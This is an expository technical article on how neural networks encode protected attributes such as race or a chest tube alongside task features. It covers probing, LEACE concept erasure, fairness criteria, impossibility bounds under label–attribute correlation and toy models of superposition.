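# Separating protected-attribute features from task features in the hidden layers of neural networks

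## Protected attributes, task features and what it means to separate them

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that a decision should not depend on. Neural networks that diagnose disease, rank job applicants or score loans often carry information about such attributes in their hidden layers, even when they were neither given the attribute as an input nor trained to detect it. Researchers in medical imaging, algorithmic fairness and interpretability have tried to remove this information, or at least keep it from affecting the decision, without damaging the features the task needs. Attribute information and task features are often mixed, in more than one sense.

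Below, Y is the task label (for example, whether the patient has the disease) and Z is the protected attribute. A task feature is information that legitimately helps predict Y.

### A network that reads chest X-rays

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied networks that take a chest X-ray and return a probability of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They used two large public collections of X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

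The image enters as a grid of pixel brightnesses. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function and passes a new list on. The list at any inner layer is the hidden representation, h, and each number in it is the activation of one unit, or neuron. In DenseNet-121, a common design for this work, the last list before the output has 1,024 entries. The final layer is the readout. It multiplies every entry of h by a weight, adds up the products and squashes the total into a probability:

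score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄h₁₀₂₄ + b, or w·h + b for short.

Each X-ray's h is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions. A direction in that space specifies how much each entry of h changes relative to the others when the point moves. The readout weights w define one such direction. Moving h along w raises the effusion score, and moving it at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. A feature such as "fluid at the base of the left lung" can be a direction that involves hundreds of neurons rather than just one.

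### Why leaving the attribute out does not keep it out

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls withholding race and sex from a network "fairness through blindness" and explains that it fails because the remaining inputs often contain the attribute in another form, known as a redundant encoding. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose system learns from twenty years of loans that people in one postcode tend to default. The data don't record skin colour, but if the postcode tracks racial origin, refusing loans there still harms people of that origin. The postcode is then a proxy for race. It may also be a real predictor of default, in which case deleting it to remove the racial information would make the system less accurate.

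Proxies are harder to identify in X-rays. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from the image alone. They define race as a social, political and legal construct. The team measured success by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, although radiologists generally believe the task is impossible. When they tested possible proxies, body-mass index alone gave 0.55, the diagnostic labels at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together about 0.65. In most cases, one ninth of the image gave almost as high a score as the whole image.

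Later work has partly explained how race can be predicted from X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, review findings that the position from which the X-ray was taken contributes heavily, and that a count of grey levels, with all anatomy discarded, is enough to predict race. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of radiology images in words, attributes the signal largely to non-biological confounders. However, it compared only images of White and Asian patients that a classifier had sorted with more than 95% confidence, so the result may reflect the easy cases. Whatever its source, the signal is too diffuse to remove by deleting a single input variable, so any separation has to happen inside the network.

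### Two kinds of entanglement

To test whether h contains Z, researchers freeze the trained network, discard its readout and train a new predictor, called a probe, to predict Z from h. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* does this for age, race and sex, using networks trained to detect disease in radiology, ophthalmology and dermatology images, and reports the probes' AUROC. A linear probe is a weighted sum, like the readout.

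A probe can succeed because Y and Z are correlated in the data, which is called statistical entanglement. In CheXpert, effusion appears in 41% of the scans of White patients and 33% of the scans of Black patients. If h held a perfect effusion feature and nothing else, a probe could still predict race from it with an AUROC of 0.54. A better design could not avoid this, because information about effusion is also information about race in these data. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, therefore treat decodability as a property of a model and an evaluation dataset together. If the same frozen network were run on patients with equal rates of effusion in both groups, the AUROC would fall to 0.5. Even 0.54 is far below 0.91, the low end of the results from Gichoya and colleagues, so effusion can explain only a small part of the race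 signal in an X-ray.

Y and Z are geometrically entangled when the network represents them along overlapping directions or in the same units, whether or not they are correlated in the data. Let v be the direction in which h moves when the attribute changes. If v has a component along the readout direction w, then w·v is not zero, and changing the attribute raises or lowers the effusion score. Testing the trained network on a balanced set of patients does not remove this effect.

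Features can also be geometrically separate without being statistically independent. A network might store effusion along one axis and sex along another, at right angles, while men in the data have effusions more often than women. Deleting the sex axis would leave the effusion axis untouched, and the effusion axis would still predict sex slightly.

### Colours and shapes

Glocker and colleagues use points on a plane to illustrate three scenarios, which they label A, B and C. Two features, h₁ and h₂, describe each point's position. The point's colour (blue or orange) represents the disease, and its shape (cross or circle) represents the protected attribute.

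- **Separate features (A).** Colour depends on h₁ alone and shape on h₂ alone. Each task can ignore the other's feature.
- **Shared features, separate readouts (B).** Both tasks need both features but combine them differently. Colour might depend on h₁ + h₂, for instance, and shape on h₁ − h₂. Knowing a point's colour still gives no help with its shape.
- **Tasks linked at both levels (C).** Colour and shape go together in the data, and the same combination of features predicts both. Solving one task solves the other, at least in part.

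In their view, a medical network with shared features and separate readouts is potentially safe, even though its representation predicts race. They want to avoid networks whose tasks are linked in both their features and their readouts. A probe can succeed on either kind of network, so its success doesn't distinguish them. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, explains why. With separate readouts, a probe for shape finds the combination h₁ − h₂ and classifies every point correctly, while with linked tasks it finds h₁ + h₂ and does about as well. Training a probe creates a new set of weights, and the probe's score measures only how well those weights classify shape, so it gives no information about the weights the colour readout uses.

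They conclude that a positive probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses an attribute. They also found that probes could predict race well above chance from the features of a network trained only on everyday photographs, with no X-rays. Even the scenario with separate features is harder to recognise than the drawing suggests. The probe fails there only if the colour network has discarded h₂, and a layer with 1,024 entries has plenty of room to keep features that its readout ignores.

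Moving the point distinguishes the cases. With separate readouts, adding t to h₁ and subtracting t from h₂ changes the shape score h₁ − h₂ by 2t and leaves the colour score h₁ + h₂ unchanged. With linked tasks, any move that changes the shape score also changes the colour score. Two attributes that can't be separated neuron by neuron can still be perfectly separable as directions. In the shared-features case, deleting the neuron h₁ damages both tasks, whereas deleting the direction h₁ − h₂ damages only shape.

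### Encoded and used

An attribute is encoded if a probe can read it from h, and used if changing its representation changes the output. The standard test of use is ablation, which means setting a unit or direction to zero, or to its average, and checking how the output changes. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) measure a feature's effect in a language model as the log-probability of the model's answer with the feature present minus the log-probability with the feature set to zero.

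Several experiments have found that networks encode information they make little use of. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes recovered linguistic properties, such as the tense of a sentence, about equally well whether or not the training task required them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied medical images in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They froze general-purpose image networks and subtracted from h the part that a linear predictor could explain from a given attribute. Linear probes had predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.942, yet removing its linear signal lowered the AUROC for chest findings by less than 0.001. The probes predicted heart failure less well, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing its linear signal lowered the AUROC for chest findings by 0.018.

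This is good evidence that the findings can be predicted without the linear sex signal. It is weaker evidence about whether any given readout was using that signal, because Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, which can learn another way to reach the same answer. A non-linear probe could also still predict sex from what was left, with a score of 0.97, so they limit their claim to linear use.

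Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found a similar gap between the information a model contains and the information that affects its output, in a task where the attribute should matter. The language model Mistral-7B had to predict how different demographic groups answer opinion surveys. One small component of the model arranged the groups roughly according to how their real opinions differ, but swapping the entire identity in the prompt changed the predictions by less than 2% of their error.

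### Who decides that a feature is legitimate

People decide whether a feature is legitimate for a given task, and nothing in h marks it as such. For example, a program that works out whom a later sentence in a short biography refers to needs the gender of the pronoun "she", but a program that screens the same woman for a job as a surgeon should not use it. In their experiments, Shan and Mueller count demographic information as relevant when the model links a name to a group, and as irrelevant when it links a profession to one. They had to make this choice before measuring anything. Ablation can then show that a feature affects the output, but not whether it should.

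A college affiliation on a résumé is harder to classify. It carries information about an applicant's training, which an employer may reasonably want, but it can also reveal the applicant's background. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that language models infer demographics from college affiliations and become biased.

Breast cancer is far rarer in men, and few people would want a diagnostic network to disregard that. The gap in effusion rates between White and Black patients seems to be the same sort of fact if the labels are right, but Glocker and colleagues warn that systematic misdiagnosis of some groups may have distorted such labels. In that case, part of the gap is an error that the network learns to repeat.

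Parraga, More and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research*, accept that choosing the sensitive attributes is not an entirely technical issue. They also relay the argument that working hours legitimately explain the income gap between men and women in Adult, a standard dataset. Someone who attributes the difference in hours to unequal care work at home could reject that argument, and measuring the network would not settle the dispute. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, similarly prove that situations calling for different intuitions about fairness can produce identical joint statistics of label, prediction and attribute.

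### Two goals

Two formal criteria of fairness recur in this literature. Write Ŷ for the network's decision. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1).

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires equal rates among people who share the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

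A flawless effusion detector on CheXpert would flag 41% of the White patients' scans and 33% of the Black patients', which violates demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for ruling out a perfect predictor. They add that a lender could satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. Equalized odds depends on the labels Y, so if those labels reflect prejudice, a network can satisfy the criterion and still reproduce that prejudice.

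Parikh and colleagues describe a counterpart of each criterion for the hidden representation h. One can try to remove all information about Z, so that h has the same distribution in every group, or only the information that goes beyond the task label Y, so that h has the same distribution across groups among people with the same Y. Any information about Z that remains in h within a label is conditional leakage. A decision that depends only on h keeps any independence from Z that h has, so full removal yields demographic parity and removal within labels yields equalized odds.

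When prevalence differs between groups, removing all group information also removes part of the effusion signal. Removing it only within labels would leave the harmless 0.54 alone, but could still remove useful information, because "effusion" is a coarse label. If patients with effusion tend to be sicker in one group than in the other, severity predicts group within the label, so removing group information there requires hiding severity as well.

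An experiment can therefore show that a method meets one goal and fails the other. Running a probe on all patients together tests for full removal. Testing for removal within labels requires running it separately on patients with the disease and patients without it. Parikh and colleagues did both on Dutch, a tabular benchmark, after discarding half the positive cases from the group that already had fewer. Training for full removal lowered the overall AUROC for the protected attribute from 0.77 to 0.52, close to chance, but among people with the same label it rose from 0.77 to 0.79.

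## Mathematical limits when the attribute and the task are correlated

Some leakage within labels was unavoidable on the Dutch benchmark. If Y and Z are correlated, no representation can be useful for Y, hide Z in the population as a whole, and also hide Z among people who share a label. The proof takes a few lines and depends on one number:

β = P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0).

β is the difference in the positive-label rate between the two groups. For effusion in CheXpert, with Z = 1 for White patients and Z = 0 for Black patients, β is 0.41 − 0.33 = 0.08. When both variables are binary, β is zero exactly when they are independent.

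### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a much stronger correlation. Its medical data are 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, on which experts marked each pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and each chest tube (a drain that lets the air out). The task Y is to detect the pneumothorax, and the attribute Z is the presence of a tube. A tube reveals past treatment, which a hospital sharing data for diagnosis may want to keep private. The same mathematics applies to any binary attribute, including demographic ones.

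| | Tube (Z = 1) | No tube (Z = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (Y = 1) | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax (Y = 0) | 170 | 15,871 |
| Total | 1,423 | 17,814 |

The rate of pneumothorax is 1,253/1,423 = 0.88 with a tube and 1,943/17,814 = 0.11 without, so β is about 0.77.

Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore make a good guess about whether the image shows a tube without seeing it. If every image with a pneumothorax gets a score of 1 and every other image gets 0, a random image with a tube outscores a random image without one 78% of the time and ties with it 20% of the time. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.89. The general formula is 1/2 + |β|/2, which also gives the 0.54 for race and effusion in CheXpert.

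He and colleagues call this kind of guess imputation and prove that it sets an upper limit on AUROC. If h is independent of Z among people with the same label, no score computed from h can predict Z with an AUROC above 1/2 + |β|/2, even with the label as an extra input. A probe AUROC above 0.89 for the tube therefore shows conditional leakage, but a lower one doesn't rule it out.

### The errors that independence costs

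Suppose h is fully independent of Z, and a classifier computes its decision Ŷ from h alone. Then Ŷ is positive at the same rate in both groups; call that rate r. Let π₁ and π₀ be the true rates of Y = 1 in the two groups, so that β = π₁ − π₀, and let e₁ and e₀ be the classifier's error rates in them. Within a group, the rate of positive decisions can differ from the rate of positive labels only through mistakes, so |π₁ − r| ≤ e₁ and |π₀ − r| ≤ e₀. Adding the two gives

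|β| = |(π₁ − r) + (r − π₀)| ≤ e₁ + e₀.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this bound in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. It assumes a binary label and two groups with equal rates of positive decisions, and it holds for any network and training method. At least one group must have an error rate of |β|/2 or more. This minimum is only 4% for effusion in CheXpert, but for the chest tubes the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 77%, so one of them is at least 39%.

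The bound gives both groups equal weight, however small one of them is, so overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in the smaller group. A classifier that makes no mistakes on images without a tube flags 11% of them. To satisfy parity, it must also flag 11% of the images with a tube, which is about 155. Even if all 155 are correct, it misses the other 1,098 pneumothoraces in that group. Its error rate is then 77% on images with a tube but under 6% overall, because tubes are rare.

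When parity is only approximate, e₁ + e₀ must be at least |β| minus the remaining gap in positive decision rates. Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on Adult, an income dataset in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn above the threshold. They trained a network to predict income while a second network tried to predict sex from its last hidden layer, and they penalised the first network when the second succeeded. With no penalty, the gap in positive decision rates was 0.189 and the group errors summed to 0.275. A strong penalty cut the gap to 0.032 and raised the sum to 0.295. A penalty ten times stronger reduced the gap only slightly further, to 0.028, but raised the sum to 0.360. The theoretical minimum at that gap is only about 0.17, so most of the error came from the network and its training.

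Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, point to accuracy parity as an alternative. It requires equal error rates in the two groups, so a perfect classifier satisfies it whatever β is.

### Linear guardedness

Full independence is hard to achieve and hard to verify, so much of the work on finished representations aims for a weaker condition. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, say that h linearly guards Z if no linear predictor b + w·h achieves a lower average loss on Z than the best constant guess. The condition must hold for every convex loss, a class that includes the squared error and the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers. They prove that it holds exactly when the groups have the same mean representation:

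E[h | Z = 1] = E[h | Z = 0].

One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Within each group, a linear predictor's average loss is therefore at least the loss it would have if every member were replaced by the group's mean. If the two groups have the same mean, the predictor gives the same output for both means, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

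For the other direction, start from the best constant guess under cross-entropy, with w = 0, and ask whether a small change in w would help. The slope of the loss with respect to w is −Cov(h, Z). With p = P(Z = 1),

Cov(h, Z) = p(1 − p) (E[h | Z = 1] − E[h | Z = 0]).

If the means differ, the slope is not zero, and a small downhill step in w gives a lower loss than the constant guess. Equal means, zero covariance and linear guardedness are therefore equivalent. This equivalence requires only that h has a finite mean and that both groups occur.

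Under linear guardedness, every linear score has the same average in both groups. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) proves an approximate version for linear readouts. The gap in average output between the groups shrinks as fewer dimensions are kept and as those dimensions depend less on Z.

Equal averages are a weak guarantee. Suppose h is a single number that equals 0 for everyone in one group, and is +1 or −1 with equal probability in the other. Both groups average 0, so h linearly guards Z, yet h² identifies the group every time. Even a simple threshold works better than guessing. If the groups are the same size, assigning people with h above 0.5 to the second group and everyone else to the first is right for 75% of people, compared with 50% for guessing. This does not contradict the theorem, because the share of correct answers is not a convex loss.

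### The LEACE formula

Many edits can equalise the group means, including one that replaces h with a constant. Belrose and colleagues looked for the smallest. Among all maps that multiply h by a matrix and add a constant, their method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, achieves linear guardedness with the smallest mean squared change to h:

r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ).

Here μ is the mean of h over everyone and Σ is its covariance matrix. The product on the right works from right to left:

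- h − μ centres the data.
- Σ^(−1/2) whitens it, which means rescaling and rotating the space so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated.
- P keeps only the part that lies along Σ^(−1/2) Cov(h, Z), the one whitened direction that is correlated with a binary Z.
- Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening.

Subtracting the result from h removes the linear signal. With a binary attribute and an invertible Σ, the formula simplifies. Write c for Cov(h, Z), which points from one group's mean to the other's. Then

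r(h) = h − a c, where a = c·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / (c·Σ⁻¹c).

The number a is proportional to the prediction of Z from a linear regression on h. LEACE therefore moves each point parallel to the line between the group means, and moves it farther the more strongly the regression predicts that it belongs to one group.

Belrose and colleagues give a small example of why whitening helps. Let h₁ and Z each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let h₂ = h₁ + Z. Only h₂ carries information about Z, so setting h₂ to zero removes that information, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces h₂ with h₁, which also removes Z but keeps the part of h₂ that came from h₁, with a mean squared change of 1.

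In practice μ, Σ and c are estimated from a sample, and the guarantee is exact only on that sample. The formula also does not include Y, so although LEACE is designed to change h as little as possible, it may not preserve the information the task needs.

### Why the two goals conflict

The law of total covariance separates Cov(h, Z) into the average covariance within each label and the covariance between the label averages. Let q = P(Y = 1). Let c₁ and c₀ be the covariance of h with Z among people with Y = 1 and with Y = 0, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean of h in those two sets. Then

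Cov(h, Z) = (1 − q) c₀ + q c₁ + p(1 − p) β (μ₁ − μ₀).

The first two terms are the within-label part, which is the linear form of conditional leakage. The last term arises from the task, because h differs between sick and healthy people and sickness is more common in one group.

He and colleagues use this identity to show that the two kinds of guardedness are incompatible. Suppose h linearly guards Z in the whole population, so that the left side is zero. Suppose it also guards Z within each label, so that c₀ and c₁ are zero. What remains is

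p(1 − p) β (μ₁ − μ₀) = 0.

Both groups occur, so p(1 − p) is not zero. If β is not zero either, then μ₁ = μ₀, and by the equivalence above no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on the task. A representation that keeps a linear task signal therefore cannot have both kinds of guardedness. The theorem assumes that Y and Z are binary and that all four combinations of them occur, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions.

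The identity also gives the direction of the leak. If h guards Z overall, the within-label part must cancel the task part, so on average it points opposite to the task direction. Among chest X-rays with the same diagnosis, those with a tube must therefore look less like pneumothorax in h, on average, than those without.

This happens even when a network has kept the two features perfectly apart. Imagine a representation with two neurons, the first equal to Y and the second equal to Z. LEACE turns the second into a constant, as one would hope, but it also changes the first to Y − β(Z − p), because Y is correlated with Z and a linear predictor could exploit that. Leaving out the constant βp, the first neuron now takes these values:

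| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.23 | 1 |
| No pneumothorax | −0.77 | 0 |

Both groups average 0.11, so the representation linearly guards Z. But anyone who knows that a patient has a pneumothorax can tell from the neuron whether the patient has a tube. Deleting the second neuron instead would have preserved the diagnosis and left no information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis implies. The representation would then not have linearly guarded Z, because the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.89.

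He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that removes c₀ and c₁ rather than Cov(h, Z). In this example, it leaves the first neuron unchanged and replaces the second with the proportion of patients with that diagnosis who have a tube.

A better eraser with the original target cannot avoid the conflict. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) derives an eraser that guards Z while leaving the covariance between h and Y unchanged. It exists as long as the directions for Y and Z are not parallel after whitening. Because this eraser preserves μ₁ − μ₀, the identity implies that it leaves a linear signal about Z within at least one label whenever β is not zero.

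### Which patients a linear readout gets wrong

In the two-neuron example, a threshold of 0.1 lies in the narrow gap between 0 and 0.23 and still diagnoses every image correctly. It flags 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. Linear guardedness thus equalises average scores but not decisions, so the error-sum bound does not apply to it. Real scores are noisy, however, and when the gap is narrow, the noise causes misdiagnoses.

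Consider any linear task score that averages d higher for sick patients than for healthy ones, both with and without a tube. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average scores of healthy patients with and without a tube, and let π₁ and π₀ be the fractions of each group who are sick. The group averages are then m₁ + π₁d and m₀ + π₀d. Guardedness makes these equal, so m₁ − m₀ = −βd, where β = π₁ − π₀. Among patients with the same health status, those with a tube therefore score βd lower on average. This shrinks the average difference between sick patients with a tube and healthy patients without one, who follow the association, from d to (1 − β)d. The average difference between sick patients without a tube and healthy patients with one grows to (1 + β)d.

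He and colleagues convert these differences into AUROCs by assuming that the score follows a normal distribution with the same variance in all four cells of the table. Suppose that before erasure the score ranks sick above healthy with an AUROC of 0.90 in pairs of every kind, and that erasure leaves the ranking within each group unchanged. The normal distribution reaches 0.90 at 1.28 standard deviations. Writing Φ for its cumulative distribution function, the pairs that follow the association fall to

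Φ((1 − 0.77) × 1.28) ≈ 0.62,

and the reverse pairs rise to Φ((1 + 0.77) × 1.28) ≈ 0.99.

The gain does not make up for the loss because the pairs that lose are far more common. In this hospital, about 39% of all sick–healthy pairs match a sick patient who has a tube with a healthy patient who doesn't, and less than 1% are the reverse. The overall AUROC would drop from 0.90 to about 0.79, and the harm would fall mainly on patients who had already received treatment.

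These figures depend on the assumptions. Real erasers also alter rankings within groups. On new images, guardedness holds only approximately, so the formula overstates the loss. The calculation covers only linear readouts, and a non-linear readout may recover much of the task signal.

### Beyond linear predictors

A stronger eraser that made h fully independent of Z would lead to the same conflict. He et al. show that if β is not zero and h is independent of Z, any score computed from h that is independent of Z given Y is also independent of Y.

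If the score is independent of Z within labels, any event defined by the score, such as "the score is above 3", has probability a₁ among people with Y = 1 and a₀ among people with Y = 0, whichever group they belong to. Its probability in group z is then a₀ + π_z(a₁ − a₀), where π_z is the share of group z with Y = 1. The two groups therefore differ by β(a₁ − a₀), where β is the difference between their shares. Full independence from Z requires this difference to be zero. Because Y and Z are correlated, β is not zero, so a₁ must equal a₀. The same holds for every event, which makes the score useless for predicting Y. This is the known incompatibility between demographic parity and equalized odds, applied to representations.

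When β is zero the conflict disappears, and a representation equal to Y meets both goals. But a representation that hides Z overall may still reveal it among people with the same label. Let Y and Z be independent fair coin flips, and let h be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. h alone gives no information about Z, but h and Y together determine it. The covariance between h and Z is positive among people with Y = 0 and negative by the same amount among people with Y = 1. The overall covariance is therefore zero, so LEACE would leave h unchanged.

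Partial versions of this seem more likely in practice than an exact exclusive-or. He et al. prove that LEACE leaves a linear signal within at least one label whenever c₀ and c₁ are non-zero and point in different directions, whatever the value of β. This happens because LEACE removes only one direction for a binary attribute, which cannot eliminate both c₀ and c₁.

### Bounds in terms of information

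The same trade-off can be measured in bits, without restricting Y and Z to two values. The mutual information I(h; Y) is the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Y. The conditional entropy H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, prove that

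I(h; Y) ≤ I(h; Z) + H(Y | Z).

The bound I(h; Y) ≤ I(h; Z) + H(Y | Z) has a short proof. h can't carry more information about Y than about Y and Z together, so I(h; Y) ≤ I(h; Y, Z) = I(h; Z) + I(h; Y | Z), and the last term is at most H(Y | Z). The proof assumes only that all the variables are discrete, which Li and colleagues justify by noting that computers store them as floating-point numbers.

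If h carries no information about Z, it can carry at most H(Y | Z) bits about the task. When Z determines Y, this limit is zero, and no classifier using h can beat random guessing. The limit is much looser for the chest tubes, where the diagnosis has about 0.65 bits of entropy and a representation independent of the tube could keep up to 0.50 bits. The error-sum bound looked much more severe on the same data because it weights both groups equally, while mutual information averages over all images, only 7% of which show a tube.

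Li and colleagues tested existing methods near the limit using coloured handwritten digits. In the training images, each digit has its own colour, with some random variation, and colour serves as the protected attribute. When the variance is zero, the colour determines the digit. The test images have random colours, so a network that relies on colour does badly on them. Earlier studies had reported results only for variances from 0.02 to 0.05. Li and colleagues extended the range down to zero, with 15 training runs at each setting, and looked for each method's breaking point, the largest variance at which it no longer did significantly better than an ordinary network. The breaking points of the four methods in their table ranged from 0.002 to 0.012, and at zero variance every method performed close to chance.

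The bound does not fully explain these results. It is the same for every method, yet one fails at 0.002 and another at 0.012. The ordinary network, which was trained without any attempt to remove colour, also did worse as the colours became more predictive. The theorem does not rule out a network that reads shape and ignores colour, which would do well on the test images even if each digit had a fixed colour in training. But shape would then predict colour perfectly on the training images, so a method that requires independence from colour there would penalise that network too.

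Li and colleagues also tested the extreme case on real data. They removed every blond man and every non-blond woman from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, so that sex determined the label (blond or not). The best of six removal methods lowered the estimated information about sex from 0.57 to 0.55 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). On a version of Adult altered in the same way, the estimate stayed at 0.69 nats, the most a yes-or-no attribute can carry. They attribute these results to the methods' training objectives, which give more weight to accuracy than to removal, so the methods keep the attribute when the two conflict completely.

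In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025) study how much of the original representation can survive erasure, without considering a task. If the erased representation r(h) is independent of the attribute Z, then I(r(h); h) ≤ H(h | Z). They assume that h takes finitely many values, more than there are groups, that no value occurs in two groups, and that the eraser takes h but not Z as input. h therefore determines Z, so H(h | Z) = H(h) − H(Z), and erasure must lose at least H(Z), which is at most one bit for a binary attribute. One bit is very little for a representation with hundreds of dimensions, but a binary diagnosis also carries at most one bit, so losing that much could remove all the information about the diagnosis. The bound is not always attainable, so the loss can be larger than H(Z).

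### What the theorems leave open about the network

None of these results depends on which neurons or directions carry which feature. For example, the representation with one neuron for Y and one for Z can be mixed so that the first neuron holds Y + Z and the second holds Y − Z. Every linear predictor on the original version has a counterpart on the mixed version with identical outputs. The mutual information and the lower bound on errors are also the same, and applying LEACE to the mixed version gives the original LEACE result, mixed in the same way.

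Ablating a neuron does distinguish the two versions, for the same reason as with the colours and shapes. Deleting the Z neuron doesn't affect the diagnosis, but deleting either mixed neuron damages it.

β also does not determine which version a network learns. Even at β = 0, a network that represents more features than it has dimensions can store the attribute and the task along overlapping directions.

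## Experiments on small networks whose features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained X-ray network, so researchers cannot look up whether it stores race and effusion along overlapping directions. To study overlap directly, they have built much simpler networks and fed them data whose features they chose. When those features are independent, β is zero and the limits for correlated labels do not apply, so any entanglement comes from the network.

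### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the standard design. It is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list h, with m entries, and then tries to rebuild x:

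h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction that feature i adds to h. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Before the ReLU, the rebuilt value of feature i is

|wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other features. That sum is interference, the amount that other features add to this output because their directions overlap with wᵢ. Without the ReLU, storing more than m features never pays. With it, negative interference costs nothing when only one feature is active, because the ReLU turns the unwanted negative outputs into zeros.

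Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

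*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case by hand. Two independent features, A and B, each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and they share a single number, h = A − B. Reading A as ReLU(h) and B as ReLU(−h) gives the right answer unless both features are present, when h is 0 and so are both readouts. At p = 0.1 this happens on 1% of inputs, and the ReLU readout explains 89% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout explains 50%, whatever p is. A low score from a linear probe therefore does not show that a feature is absent. No linear edit can separate the two features either, because removing the linear signal of A from a single number requires making that number constant, which also removes B.

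The same arithmetic suggests which features are likely to share a direction. If A and B have different frequencies, sharing produces 2·P(A)·P(B) errors per input on average, while keeping only the more common feature produces one error each time the rarer one appears. Sharing therefore produces fewer errors only if the more common feature is present in fewer than half of the inputs. Sex, coded as a yes-or-no feature, is close to that limit, while a rare disease and membership in a small ethnic group are well below it.

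When there are more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 at right angles and 1 or −1 when they lie on the same line. If d directions share m dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) or more (the Welch bound). For 16 features in four dimensions, the bound is 0.45.

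### How correlation changes the arrangement

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that were always present or absent together, though their values varied independently. Networks with enough capacity represented these features in orthogonal directions. In a network with two groups of ten features and only ten dimensions, the features within each group were nearly orthogonal, and the overlaps were between features from different groups. With less capacity, the networks placed correlated features side by side. With even less, the networks merged them, keeping their sum and discarding their difference. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

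Merging is the worst of these outcomes for anyone who wants to separate two features later, because h then contains nothing that distinguishes them and no edit can restore the difference. Whether features merge also depends on how common they are. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, no pair merged when features were present in 5% of inputs or fewer, and all three merged when features were present in about 25 to 50%.

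Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that interference, which the accounts above treat as harmful, can also help. They define features as being in superposition if each one's direction overlaps with at least one other's and some decoder can recover their values to a chosen accuracy. The superposition is linear if a linear decoder reaches that accuracy, and non-linear if only a non-linear decoder does. For example, if the required accuracy is 80% of the variance, the pair sharing one number above is in non-linear superposition at p = 0.1, because the ReLU readout reaches that accuracy and no linear readout does.

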